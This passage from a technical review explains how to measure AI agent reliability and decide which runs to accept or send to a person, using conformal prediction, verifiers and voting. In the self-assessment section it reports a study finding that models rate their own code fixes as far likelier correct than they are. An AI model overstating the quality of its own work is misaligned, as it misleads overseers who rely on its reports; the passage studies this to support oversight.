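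The results also show that repeating each task adds little to the precision of an average. The reported standard errors imply that differences between tasks account for about 82% of the variance of a single run for Claude Opus 5, and 47% for Kimi-K3. With twenty runs per task, Opus 5's pass@1 had a standard error of 1.9 points, compared with the 2.1 that one run per task would have given. If Li and colleagues had been able to use the same 10,140 runs on 10,140 different tasks, the standard error would have been about 0.5 points.

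An agent that fails a task 14% of the time would still pass 20 out of 20 runs about 5% of the time, so a perfect record does not guarantee that it will always succeed. The tasks are synthetic versions of confidential business cases, and Li and colleagues do not claim that they represent business work in general. The intervals therefore describe uncertainty about similar tasks, not about any particular company's requests.

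Training can raise consistency without making many new tasks solvable. Li and colleagues trained the model Qwen3.8-27B on separate Thinkingbox tasks, which raised its average pass rate from 51.7% to 60.8%. When Milletarì and Kundu compared the two versions, the 95% intervals for the change in pass@5 and pass@20 included zero, while their estimates of pass^k rose. Despite the higher average, the trained model did worse on 28 of 104 banking tasks and better on 69. Milletarì and Kundu found significant changes on 46 of these tasks, compared with about five expected by chance.

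### What a consistency score rewards

Rabanser and colleagues ran 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic five times on each task in two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 tasks that involve web browsing, files and several steps of reasoning. The researchers used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench, because an earlier audit had found errors in the other 24.

Their score for outcome consistency is the average over tasks of

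(2p̂ − 1)²,

where p̂ is the share of the five runs that succeeded. A task scores 1 if all five runs end the same way, 0.36 if one run differs from the other four, and 0.04 if the split is three to two. The score rewards repetition whether or not the work is right, so an agent that fails every run on every task gets a perfect 1. The agent that is perfect on 80% of tasks and hopeless on the rest also scores 1.

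Measuring an agent's consistency with five runs slightly overstates it. On a task with a true success rate of 50%, the consistency score should be 0, but over five runs it averages 0.2 because four or five results sometimes match by chance.

Rabanser and colleagues found low outcome consistency across all the models, and the newest ones did not reliably improve on both benchmarks. Agents tended to choose similar kinds of actions from run to run but in a different order, and their use of computing resources varied widely, especially on GAIA. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models can solve a task in more ways, so their runs vary more. Small models could also score as more consistent because they fail more tasks every time. Reporting pass^k next to the consistency score would help distinguish these explanations. Small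 differences on τ-bench also mean little, since with 26 tasks the standard error of an average pass rate can be as large as 10 points.

### Why runs of the same task differ

The most obvious source of variation is the randomness in how a language model picks each word, which a setting called temperature controls. Rabanser and colleagues set it to zero where the model allowed it, and the runs still differed. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of the additions can slightly change the result. On a shared server, that order can depend on how many other requests arrive at the same time. One different word early in a run can lead the agent to take different steps afterward.

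*On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues, 2026) tested several sources of variation on OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop computer tasks. One agent built on GPT-5 solved about 78% of the tasks at least once in ten runs but only about 36% in all ten. The researchers then changed one factor at a time and compared pass^3 on the same tasks.

Removing the randomness, by setting the temperature to zero and using software whose arithmetic does not depend on other requests, had mixed effects. It raised pass^3 from 12.5% to 18.0% for the model OpenCUA and from 15.2% to 20.5% for UI-TARS-1.5, but lowered it from 22.2% to 16.6% for a small Qwen model. A deterministic agent can repeat the same bad choice in every run. All three models still had a lower pass^3 than pass^1, so some variation remained. Making the agent follow the same written plan in every run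 brought the Qwen model's pass^3 back to about its original level and added little for the other two.

Changes to the environment can also make an agent less reliable, even when they should not affect the task. When Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues made cosmetic changes to the desktop between runs, Claude Sonnet 4.6's pass^3 fell from 61.2% to 55.7%. GPT-5 had a smaller drop that was not statistically significant, and Kimi 2.5 hardly changed.

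Unclear instructions had a larger effect for some models. If a request has two reasonable readings and the grader accepts only one, an agent that sometimes chooses the other will look unreliable. Rewriting the instructions to state the success criteria raised pass^3 from 45.4% to 57.6% for GPT-5 and from 61.2% to 67.3% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, with a smaller gain for Kimi 2.5. The rewritten instructions drew on the grading script, which real users can't see, so these gains are probably larger than a deployed agent would get from asking users to clarify their requests.

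In customer-service tests, the customer's wording can also change between runs, as it does in Thinkingbox, where a language model plays the customer. Li and colleagues audited 19,390 of its messages, and two model judges flagged 6.3% as containing unsupported or contradictory claims. Human reviewers confirmed only about half of a sample of these flags, so the true share may be lower. But the flagged share ranged from 0.4% in conversations with one agent to 24% with another, so some of the failures counted against an agent may have started with the simulated customer. If the shop repeats its own tests with a simulated Ms Ortiz, it should read some of the failed conversations to check that she gave the right order number.

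## Deciding which results to accept and which to pass to a person

An agent that fails on 4% of requests will keep producing wrong refunds, and the shop may want a person to catch some of them. Suppose the agent prepares each refund but holds the payment until a verifier has scored the run. The shop accepts runs that score above a threshold and passes the rest to a person. It can use a calibration set of 300 runs with known outcomes to choose the threshold and to work out what it may claim about errors in the runs it accepts.

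### Split conformal prediction

Vladimir Vovk and collaborators began developing conformal prediction in the late 1990s. The split version uses one part of the data to build a score and another part to set a threshold. Suppose a shop's model reads each request and gives a probability to each of four resolutions: full refund, partial refund, store credit and refusal. The shop wants a shortlist that contains the correct resolution at least 90% of the time.

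1. Reviewers determine the correct resolution for 300 requests that the engineers did not use to build the model.
2. For each request, the shop computes one minus the probability that the model gave to the correct resolution. A high score means that the model found the correct answer unlikely.
3. The shop sorts the 300 scores and takes the 271st smallest as its threshold, because 90% of 301 is 270.9, which it rounds up.
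4. For a new request, the shortlist contains every resolution whose score is at or below the threshold. If the threshold is 0.85, that means every resolution with a probability of at least 15%.

If the new request is exchangeable with the other 300, its score is equally likely to have any of the 301 ranks. The probability that it is at or below the threshold is therefore at least 271/301, or just over 90%. This holds even if the model's probabilities are inaccurate. A poor model produces longer shortlists, but they still contain the correct resolution 90% of the time. If the shortlist has only one resolution, the agent can proceed, and otherwise it can ask a person.

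### A budget for accepted errors

For a finished refund, the shop needs a yes or no instead of a shortlist. *Conformal Risk Control* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022) extends the method from shortlists to any bounded loss that never rises as the rule becomes more cautious. Here the loss is 1 if the shop accepts a wrong result and 0 otherwise. A run passed to a person has a loss of 0, so the loss doesn't include any mistakes the reviewer makes.

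The shop chooses the loosest threshold that satisfies

(n/(n + 1)) × observed loss + 1/(n + 1) ≤ α,

where n is the number of calibration runs, the observed loss is the share of them that the rule accepts and that are wrong, and α is the error budget. With k accepted failures in 300 runs, the left side is (k + 1)/301. For a budget of 2%, the shop can allow 5 accepted failures, because 6/301 is 1.99%. A sixth would bring the total to 2.33%.

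To see why this works, suppose the shop knew the outcome of the next run. It could then choose the loosest threshold that accepts failures in at most 2% of all 301 runs. The new run is equally likely to be any of the 301, so its chance of being an accepted failure would be at most 2%. Because the shop doesn't know the outcome, it assumes the worst and adds one accepted failure to its count. This can't make the threshold looser, so the new run's chance of being an accepted failure is still at most 2%.

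In the shop's earlier rule, 3 of the 240 accepted results were wrong, which gives 4/301, or 1.3%. The shop could loosen the threshold as long as it accepted no more than five failures. With a budget of 5%, it could accept everything, because all 12 failures give 13/301, or 4.3%. With a budget below 1/301, about 0.33%, it would have to pass every run to a person. *A uniform improvement to conformal risk control via a generalization of e-closure* (2026) claims that this rule can be improved while keeping the same bound on the expected loss.

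### Why 95% confidence allows only one accepted failure

The 2% guarantee holds on average across possible calibration sets, but the shop will probably calibrate once and use the same threshold for months. If runs are independent and scores never tie, about 44% of possible calibration sets would give the refund agent a threshold that lets through more than 2%, and about 5% would give one that lets through more than 3.5%.

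A high-confidence rule limits how often this happens. Suppose the shop fixes a threshold before looking at the 300 outcomes. If the true rate of accepted failures were 2%, the shop would have a 1.7% chance of seeing at most one accepted failure and a 6.0% chance of seeing at most two. For 95% confidence, the chance of seeing so few must be no more than 5%, so the rule allows only 1 accepted failure, compared with 5 under the average guarantee. The relative gap narrows with more data. With 1,000 calibration runs, the high-confidence rule allows 12 accepted failures and the average guarantee allows 19.

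### Choosing among many thresholds

The shop would rather try many thresholds and keep the loosest one that passes, but each test adds another chance of passing a threshold that is too loose. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) gives the formula for the chance that at least one such threshold passes when the tests are independent. With 20 such thresholds, each with a 5% chance of passing, that chance is 64%.

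*Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) tests, for each threshold, the hypothesis that its error rate is above the budget. For the shop, the p-value is the chance of seeing this few accepted failures or fewer if the true rate were exactly 2%. The method certifies a threshold when its p-value is small enough even after allowing for all the other tests.

The simplest allowance, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of thresholds. With 20 thresholds, each p-value must be at most 0.25%. A threshold with no accepted failures in 300 runs has a p-value of 0.23% and barely passes. With 100 thresholds, the limit is 0.05%, so no threshold can pass with 300 runs, however good the verifier is.

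Fixed-sequence testing avoids most of this loss. The shop tests the strictest threshold first, then tests looser ones in order, allowing the full 5% error probability for each test, and stops at the first threshold that fails. To certify a bad threshold, the shop would have to pass the first one in the sequence that is too loose, which happens at most 5% of the time. The shop can therefore allow one accepted failure, as it could for a single threshold fixed in advance. It must choose the order without looking at the calibration outcomes, and the runs must be i.i.d., as for other high-confidence guarantees.

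### Errors among accepted results

A customer whose refund the shop has accepted might ask how often accepted refunds are wrong. The 2% budget doesn't answer this, because it counts accepted errors as a share of all runs, including those that went to a person. The two rates are related by

wrong among accepted = (accepted and wrong)/(accepted).

If 2% of all runs are both accepted and wrong, the maximum allowed, then 2.5% of the accepted results are wrong when the rule accepts 80% of runs, and 10% are wrong when it accepts only 20%.

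Conformal risk control cannot use this second rate directly as its loss, because the rate can rise or fall as the threshold loosens. If 3 of 100 accepted results are wrong and a looser threshold admits another 100 correct ones, the rate falls from 3% to 1.5%. *Conformal Risk Control* proves that, for such losses, the method's actual error can come arbitrarily close to the maximum possible loss. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) extends the method to these cases, and *Learn then Test* does not require the loss to move in only one direction.

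If the shop fixes the threshold in advance, it can treat the accepted runs as its sample. Three errors in 240 accepted runs give an upper bound of about 3.2% on their error rate, at 95% confidence. To claim at most 2%, the shop could have only one error among the 240. Fixed-sequence testing needs more care here, because a very strict threshold accepts too few runs to support the claim. Even with no errors, the shop needs 149 accepted runs to claim at most 2%, so it should start the sequence at a threshold where it expects to accept well over 149.

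### A group that nearly always fails

The 2% budget can hide a group of requests that the agent nearly always gets wrong, as the 4% average did in the foreign-currency example. If 5 of the 300 calibration requests concern gift cards and the rule accepts a wrong refund for all 5, the rule still meets the budget as long as every other result it accepts is correct, and nobody at the shop would review gift-card refunds.

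The shop could set a separate threshold for gift cards. At a 2% budget, it would need at least 49 calibration runs from that group before it could accept any gift-card requests, even if the group's errors all scored below the threshold. Until then, it can send them all to a person.

Another approach estimates reliability from similar past cases. In *Budgeted Act-or-Defer Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation with Local Reliability Bounds*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026) had three language models debate multiple-choice questions for up to four rounds. After each round, the system found the past debates most similar to the current one and calculated how often their answers had been right. It then subtracted one allowance for how those debates differed from the current one and another for the limited sample, and gave its own answer only if the result was high enough. The share of questions it answered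 itself reached 84%, and its accuracy on the questions it answered reached 96%.

The guarantee assumes that the first allowance is large enough and that the summary of each debate leaves out little that affects correctness. It also requires a large error budget. In the paper's settings, the second allowance is 7.6 percentage points even with 512 similar cases, the largest number used. With the other parts of the budget added, the system can act only if its error budget is at least 12.6%. On the ARC-Challenge benchmark, the models' final answers were wrong about 5% of the time, so always acting on them would also satisfy any such budget.

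### KnowNo and calibration over whole plans

*Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) introduced KnowNo, a system for robots that take instructions in everyday language and an early example of calibrating a whole plan. A language model proposes four possible next steps, labeled A to D, and the software adds a fifth option for anything not listed. The model then gives each option a probability. If someone asks the robot to put "the bowl" in the microwave and there are two bowls on the counter, both bowls may be plausible choices.

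For a single step, KnowNo uses split conformal prediction to shortlist the robot's options. If one option remains, the robot carries it out. If several remain, the robot asks a person to choose, and the person stops it if the correct option is missing.

A guarantee is harder to give for several steps than for one, because each action changes what the robot sees next. Ren and colleagues treat each calibration plan as one data point and score it by the lowest probability that the model gave to a correct step. If the probabilities for the three correct steps are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.8, the plan scores 0.6. They then rank these scores to set the threshold.

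During a new task, the robot applies the same threshold at every step. The correct steps are all on their shortlists exactly when the lowest of their probabilities is above the threshold, so a guarantee for the plan score covers the whole plan, however the steps depend on one another. If three steps had separate guarantees instead, each would have to hold 91.7% of the time for their failure rates to add up to at most 25%.

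KnowNo also uses the high-confidence version. With 400 calibration scenarios and 99% confidence, a target of 85% success requires calibrating at about 89%.

In one experiment, a robot arm sorted three toy food items according to a simulated person's preferences, only some of which the language model knew. The target was 75% success. Over 50 trials, the results were:

| Method | Task success | Steps with a request for help | Trials with a request for help |
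|---|---|---|---|
| KnowNo | 74% | 58% | 92% |
| Options added until their probabilities reach a set total | 72% | 72% | 100% |
| No help | 38% | 0% | 0% |

KnowNo completed the task in 37 of 50 trials. That is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 60% to 85%, so the trials can't confirm that it met the target precisely, as Ren and colleagues say. The plan was right in 76% of trials, slightly more than the 74% in which the task was completed. The guarantee covers only the plan. It assumes that the robot can physically carry out each step, that the text given to the model describes the objects correctly, that people always give the right help, and that new scenarios come from the same population as the calibration ones.

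The high success rate depended on people, who had to help in 46 of the 50 trials. A shop with a similar rule might meet its target but interrupt its staff on nearly every refund.

### Calibrating complete runs

Opoku and Banahene (2026), in *ToolChain-CRC*, apply conformal risk control to agents that retrieve documents and call tools. Their method, published in June, treats one complete run as one data point. Each step gets a risk score S between 0 and 1, and the score for the run is

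1 − (1 − S₁)(1 − S₂) ... (1 − S_T),

where T is the number of steps. Ten steps with a risk score of 5% each give a run score of 40%. As a forecast of failure, this would be wrong whenever the steps depend on one another. As a score for ranking runs it is safe, because the calibration uses the known outcomes of complete runs to set the threshold.

The loss is 1 when the rule accepts a run in which an audit found a failed step, so the audit is as important as the score. An audit of only the final answer will miss runs in which the agent reached a plausible answer from the wrong document, and calibrating against that audit will not limit such errors. But an audit that counts any failed step will also fail runs in which the agent noticed and corrected its mistake.

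Opoku and Banahene tested the method on simulated failures and on tasks built from SQuAD, a public collection of questions about short passages. In the most realistic test, an agent retrieved a passage, sometimes used a counting tool, and then either answered or asked for intervention. They made the second half of the test harder, so the runs no longer resembled the calibration set and the exact guarantee did not apply. The target for accepted failures was 8% of all runs.

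| Rule, on the harder tasks | Accepted and wrong | Sent for intervention | Wrong among accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated on the final answer only | 35.5% | 56.4% | 81% |
| Full ToolChain-CRC | 5.5% | 86.4% | 40% |

The last column follows from the other two. ToolChain-CRC met its target, but it accepted only 13.6% of runs, and about two in five of those were wrong. A rule that sent every run to a person would have scored 0% in the first column. This was a severe test, since retrieval failed on 91% of the tasks, but it shows that a method can have a low rate of accepted errors even when many of the results users receive are wrong.

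A version that used the whole run but kept its original threshold let through 22.9%, nearly three times the target. ToolChain-CRC did better by giving more weight to calibration runs that resembled the current ones. None of the experiments used a commercial language model, and the tools were simple programs, so the results provide little evidence about how the method would perform on an agent like the shop's.

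### Calibrating single actions

*CORA* (Feng, Du and colleagues, April 2026) decides whether to accept each action before an agent carries it out on a phone. A trained model called the Guardian takes the user's goal, the screen and the proposed tap or text entry, and estimates the risk of harm. The loss is 1 if the system carries out a harmful action. When the risk is above the calibrated threshold, a second model recommends that the agent ask the user, reconsider or stop.

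This arrangement suits irreversible actions because it can block a payment before the money leaves. But a limit per action is a weaker guarantee than the same limit per task. If 1% of proposed actions are harmful and get through, as many as 10% of ten-action tasks could contain a harmful action. Feng and colleagues also describe a 1% budget as limiting harm to 1% of autonomous actions, but their formula limits it to 1% of all proposed actions, so the rate among the actions that the phone carries out can be higher.

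Feng and colleagues built a benchmark with 150 harmful tasks, such as ones that lead to an unwanted payment, and 150 harmless ones. A language model judged each action, after the researchers checked a sample of its judgments against human labels. On the harmful tasks, CORA scored 79.8% on a measure of whether it intervened correctly, compared with 44.4% for AutoGLM, an agent with no such safeguard. On the harmless tasks, CORA intervened unnecessarily 0.4% of the time.

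However, CORA's rate of harmful actions on the harmful tasks was 4.37%, no better than the unguarded agent's 3.58%. GPT-5's rate was only 0.40%, but it scored 37.5% on correct intervention, and Feng and colleagues argue that an agent can keep its harm rate low by doing very little. That is a fair objection to ranking systems by harm alone, but it does not show that CORA reduced harm.

The statistical guarantee is also uncertain, because actions in the same run are not exchangeable. Feng and colleagues divide the data into segments of runs, which reduces the dependence between actions but does not remove it. Their benchmark came from a different source than the calibration data, so the guarantee would not automatically apply to it.

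Rules for single steps can still save people time. In *Conformal Risk Control for AI-Assisted Mathematical Derivations*, Karuturi, Bukkapatnam and Patel calibrated a rule that decides which proof steps a researcher can accept without checking. In a study with 10 machine-learning researchers and 100 derivations, the rule cut the time to a correct proof by 41% compared with checking every step by hand. It also led to 77% fewer errors carrying through to later steps.

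### How well agents judge their own work

The simplest verifier is the agent's own model, asked how likely the finished work is to be correct. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 100 programming tasks from SWE-bench Pro. For each of three models, one agent wrote a fix and a second agent, using the same model, reviewed it. The reviewer could explore the code but not run the tests.

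| Model | Average predicted success | Actual success |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 73% | 35% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% |

Some of the rejected fixes may have been correct, since OpenAI's audit later found about 30% of the benchmark's tasks broken. Those broken tasks are too few to explain Gemini's 55-point gap. Newer models may judge their own work more accurately than these three.

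For an acceptance rule, how well a reviewer ranks results matters more than whether it is overconfident. If a reviewer always gave 90% to good work and 80% to bad work, a threshold of 85% would separate the two perfectly, even though its predictions could be far too high. Researchers measure ranking with the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen success scores higher than a randomly chosen failure. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The reviewers scored 0.58 for GPT, 0.55 for Claude and 0.51 for Gemini, and none of these is statistically distinguishable from guessing.

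Telling the reviewer to look for bugs reduced overconfidence by up to 15 percentage points. For GPT, it lowered the estimates for good and bad fixes by nearly the same amount, so the ranking did not improve. A standard rescaling of the original predictions corrected GPT's average confidence much better than the new prompt did, but rescaling does not change the ranking. For Claude, looking for bugs raised the AUROC from 0.55 to 0.64, although with 100 tasks this could be chance. Kaddour and colleagues report that it also raised the cost of a review from $0.23 to $0.52.

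### What a poor score costs

The proofs behind these acceptance rules hold for any score, even a random one. But if a score doesn't separate good runs from bad ones, the failures are spread throughout the ranking, and the rule reaches its limit after accepting only a few runs. The table shows what would happen to the shop's 300 calibration runs, 12 of which failed, with a 2% budget.

| | Perfect ranking | Random ranking |
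|---|---|---|
| Average guarantee, 5 accepted failures | 293 accepted, 7 to a person | About 138 accepted, 162 to a person |
| 95% confidence, 1 accepted failure | 289 accepted, 11 to a person | About 45 accepted, 255 to a person |

At five minutes per review, the shop spends 35 minutes on reviews to meet the average guarantee with a perfect ranking and 13.5 hours with a random one. With the random ranking, about 4% of the accepted refunds are still wrong, so the rule stays within its budget only by accepting fewer refunds.

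The average rule can accept even fewer runs from an agent that fails more often. At GPT-5.2-Codex's 35% success rate, if the runs were ranked at random, the rule would accept only about 8 of 300 before the sixth failure. Ren and colleagues saw the same effect when they replaced KnowNo's language model with GPT-3.5, which was biased toward options D and E regardless of their content. The system still reached its target success rate, but it asked for help more often.

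## Using several attempts at the same task

The shop can also run the agent several times on one request. It can then pay the amount that most runs agree on, let a verifier choose one run, or give a person a short list that probably contains a correct refund. All three methods pick from the agent's attempts, so none can succeed more often than pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. This limit can still leave plenty of room for improvement, as it did for Kimi-K3 in Thinkingbox.

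### Voting on an answer

Suppose that each run computes the right amount for a request with probability p, that p is above one half, and that the runs are independent once the request is fixed. If more than half of K runs give the right amount, it wins the vote. A wrong vote therefore requires the share of right answers, which averages p, to fall to one half or lower. Hoeffding's inequality limits how often an average can stray that far, so the chance of a wrong vote is at most

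exp(−2K(p − 1/2)²).

Mouzouni uses this bound to plan sample sizes. If p is 70%, 58 runs are enough to keep the chance of a wrong vote below 1%. The bound overestimates this chance. With p at 80% and 11 runs, it gives 13.8%, while the exact chance is 1.2%.

More runs make the final answer less likely to be right when the most common answer is wrong. Suppose the refund policy changed last month, and on one request 60% of runs read the old page and compute $40 instead of $35. The table compares this request with one on which 80% of runs are right.

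| Runs in the vote | Vote is right if 80% of runs are right | Vote is right if 40% are right and 60% share one wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 40% |
| 5 | 94.2% | 31.7% |
| 11 | 98.8% | 24.6% |
| 21 | 99.9% | 17.4% |

Voting across runs makes an agent that is sometimes wrong about a request either nearly always right or nearly always wrong about it. A wrong result looks convincing because a large majority of runs agree on it.

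A large enough vote will almost certainly find the right answer if that answer is more common than any other, even when most runs are wrong. For example, if 40% of runs give the right amount and the rest split evenly among three wrong ones, each wrong amount gets only 20%. Mouzouni's analysis is therefore too pessimistic in having voting fail whenever p is one half or lower. With unlimited runs, the accuracy of voting equals the share of requests for which the right answer is the most common.

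In practice, that share may be only slightly higher than the accuracy of a single run. Mouzouni compared a single sample from GPT-4.1 with a vote among 20 samples. The error rate fell from 6.4% to 4.6% on school mathematics problems, from 21.2% to 20.0% on multiple-choice knowledge questions, and from 24.8% to 24.0% on film recommendations. The intervals around these figures overlap, so the small gains could be due to chance. The model made most of the errors repeatedly.

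Shared causes of error weaken the vote further. If the outcomes of runs on the same request have a pairwise correlation of r, K runs carry about as much information as K/(1 + (K − 1)r) independent runs. At a correlation of 0.1, 20 runs are equivalent to about 7 independent ones, and no number of runs is equivalent to more than 10. Five runs that all query the same outdated customer database may provide little more information than one.

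### Mouzouni's reliability level

In February 2026, Mouzouni proposed a single number, the reliability level, to help a team decide whether to deploy a system that answers by voting. The procedure has four steps:

1. Ask the system each of n calibration questions several times, typically 10.
2. Group answers that mean the same thing, such as "42" and "42.0".
3. Rank the groups by size.
4. Have a person check whether the top-ranked answer is right.

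The reliability level is then

(number of questions whose top-ranked answer is right)/(n + 1).

If the shop did this with 300 requests and the top-ranked amount was right for 288, the level would be 288/301, or 95.7%. The ordinary accuracy would be 288/300, or 96%. The only difference is the 1 that conformal prediction adds to the denominator.

Mouzouni describes the reliability level as a lower bound on the accuracy of future votes. Split conformal prediction guarantees an average coverage of at least 90% if the team chooses 90% before it sees the data, whereas the reliability level is the highest target that the calibration data meet. On average, this level is slightly below the true accuracy, by a factor of n/(n + 1), but it can easily be too high for the one calibration set that a team has. If the true accuracy of voting were 96%, about 46% of possible sets of 300 requests would give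 a level above 96%. A 95% lower confidence bound would be too high for at most 5% of them.

The difference between the reliability level and the exact 95% lower confidence bound is largest for small samples, and Mouzouni suggests that 50 quick human checks are enough. With 48 right answers out of 50, the reliability level is 94.1% and the lower bound is 87.9%.

Mouzouni's results fit this reading. GPT-4.1 had a level of 83.4% on the multiple-choice knowledge questions, but its votes were right on only 79.8% of the separate test questions. The figures were 69.9% and 64.6% on a set of programming problems. The level was slightly below the test accuracy on the other three benchmarks. Differences of this size are ordinary sampling error for an estimate of accuracy, but they contradict Mouzouni's statement that the gap between the level and test performance is at most 0.2 percentage points with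 500 calibration questions.

For the programming problems, the groups were programs that pass the tests and programs that fail them, so counting the votes required running the tests first. A team that has such tests could pick a program that passes instead of taking a vote.

All the experiments used single questions and answers, and Mouzouni leaves agents that take several turns to future work. The formula would apply to agents, since it only needs a final answer that people can group and check. But two runs of a refund task can produce the same amount and have different effects on the customer's account, and a vote on the amount doesn't capture that difference.

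### Returning a set that probably contains a success

Returning a set of results can keep a correct one that is too rare to win a vote. *Conf-Gen* (Loaiza-Ganem, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) adapts conformal risk control, which bounds an average loss, to the outputs of generative models. One of its tests used WebVoyager, a benchmark of tasks on real websites, such as finding a research paper or reserving a hotel.

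After each attempt at the task, the agent estimates how much of it is complete, from 0 to 1. The agent keeps starting over from scratch until an estimate is above a threshold or it reaches the maximum of about ten attempts. The procedure then returns every attempt. A higher threshold can add attempts to this set but never remove any, so it can only raise the chance that the set contains a success.

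Calibration finds the lowest threshold at which enough calibration tasks have a successful attempt in their sets. For a target of 80% with 300 tasks, at least 241 sets must contain one. If the new task is exchangeable with the calibration tasks, its set contains a successful attempt with probability at least 80%, averaged over possible draws of the calibration tasks. As with the shortlists of refund resolutions, poor scores make the sets larger, but the guarantee still holds.

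When every attempt at a task fails, no threshold can help. In the theory, the procedure may therefore abstain, and an abstention counts as meeting the requirement. If the target is higher than the share of tasks that the agent can solve in ten attempts, the procedure can meet it only by abstaining.

Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues removed tasks that advertisements, login pages or blocks on automated browsing made impossible, leaving 542 of 643. They calibrated on 80% of these and tested on the rest. A single attempt succeeded about 60% of the time. The sets reached a guaranteed rate above 65% with fewer than two attempts on average, and nearly 80% with more attempts. If every task had a 60% chance of success on each attempt, at least one of two attempts would have succeeded 84% of the time, so the agent probably kept failing at the same tasks. With about 108 test tasks, each measured rate has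 a standard error of four to five percentage points.

These percentages are not success rates for a user who wants one finished task. A user who picks at random from a set with one failed booking and one successful one has a 50% chance of getting the successful one. The procedure could instead return only the last attempt, which usually has the highest self-estimate. The guarantee would then also require the assumption that a higher threshold leads to better choices on average, because adding an attempt could replace a success with a failure.

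The agent ran on GPT-4.1, and the same model judged which attempts succeeded, so the guarantee covers the judge's approval rather than actual success. A lenient judge inflates the measured success rate more here than in a test with one run per task, because each extra attempt is another chance for a mistaken pass. If the judge wrongly passes 5% of failed attempts and the agent fails a task ten times, there is a 40% chance that the judge passes at least one of those attempts.

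### Choosing one result with a verifier

The same mistake limits any procedure that retries until a verifier is satisfied. Suppose the agent succeeds at a request with probability p on each attempt, and the verifier accepts a share a of correct results and a share b of wrong ones. Each attempt can end in three ways:

- correct and accepted, with probability pa
- wrong and accepted, with probability (1 − p)b
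- rejected, in which case the agent tries again.

Rejected attempts only cause delay. When the verifier finally accepts a result, the chance that it is correct is

pa/(pa + (1 − p)b).

This formula does not depend on the number of attempts. If p is 60% and the verifier accepts 90% of correct results and 20% of wrong ones, an accepted result is correct 87.1% of the time. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time on its first attempt is therefore more reliable than this one, however many times this one retries.

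Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) identified this ceiling in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*. Under the formula, if b is zero, as for a sound proof checker, every accepted result is correct, and rejecting a lot of good work only increases the number of attempts needed. If the verifier accepts right and wrong results at the same rate, the ceiling is p, and retrying doesn't help. Kaddour and colleagues tested model reviewers on programming tasks and found them barely better than chance at ranking good fixes above bad ones, so an agent relying on them would gain little from retrying.

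Differences in difficulty between requests make the problem worse. The verifier soon accepts a result for the easy requests, so the extra attempts go mostly to the hard ones, where an accepted result is more likely to be wrong. In the table, the agent succeeds on 90% of attempts at the easy half of the requests and 5% of attempts at the hard half, with the same verifier. Requests without an accepted result go to a person.

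| Attempts allowed | Requests with a correct result accepted | Requests with a wrong result accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42.8% | 10.5% |
| 2 | 51.4% | 17.9% |
| 3 | 53.8% | 23.5% |
| 10 | 57.7% | 38.9% |
| No limit | 58.4% | 41.6% |

Raising the limit from three attempts to ten adds about 4 correct refunds and 15 wrong ones per 100 requests. If a wrong refund costs the shop as much as a correct one saves, the best limit is two attempts. If it costs twice as much, the best limit is one. If it costs more than about four times as much, the shop should send every request to a person.

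Stroebl and colleagues found the same pattern on HumanEval, a programming benchmark. They used its original tests as the verifier and a much more extensive set to determine which programs were correct, and drew at least 200 programs per problem from each model. Among programs that passed the original tests, those by weaker models failed the extensive tests more often. Some weaker models could not have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o even with unlimited retries. With a penalty for wrong programs, the best number of attempts was often below 10, and zero for some weak models. Problems with poor tests caused most of the effect. Stroebl and colleagues note that they would have missed the gap if they had used the original tests both to choose programs and to score them.

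The models in that study are old. Newer ones would have a higher ceiling because their p is higher, but the ceiling remains unless b falls to zero. *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) found that some solutions that passed an automatic check failed manual review. The gap between the two results persisted at every number of samples tried and was larger on harder problems. Both studies looked at single answers, so the ceiling for agents with tools remains largely unmeasured.

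To get a guarantee, the shop can treat the whole procedure, including the retries and the verifier, as a single agent. It would run the procedure once on each of 300 random requests, grade the final results, and bound the failure rate as before. The grader must be independent of the verifier and stricter than it, or it will pass the same errors the verifier missed.

### A million steps without an error

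Voting on whole tasks works poorly on long ones, because an agent that rarely finishes a task correctly will seldom produce a correct majority. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) describes a system called MAKER that takes a vote on every step instead. MAKER solved the Towers of Hanoi puzzle with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves. In the puzzle, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, using a third peg and never placing a larger disk on a smaller one.

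MAKER gives each move to a fresh call of a language model, with only the information needed for that move. The call returns the move and the resulting position. MAKER repeats the call until one answer has k more votes than any other, then passes that answer to the next step. It discards responses with warning signs, such as bad formatting, instead of repairing them, because a model that gets the format wrong may also have reasoned badly.

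For the error model, Meyerson and colleagues take the worst case, in which all wrong votes go to the same answer. Let p be the chance that a single vote is right. Any sequence of votes that ends with the right answer k ahead has a mirror image that ends with the wrong answer k ahead. The mirror image swaps right and wrong votes, so its probability is smaller by a factor of ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ. The chance that the right answer wins is therefore

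1/(1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ).

Raising the required lead by one vote multiplies the odds of a correct step by p/(1 − p), which is 99 when p is 99%. The table gives the smallest lead that would be enough to finish all 1,048,575 steps without an error at least 95% of the time, if p were the same at every step and votes were independent.

| Chance that one vote is right | Lead needed (k) | Average votes per step |
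|---|---|---|
| 99% | 4 | About 4 |
| 90% | 8 | About 10 |
| 60% | 42 | About 210 |

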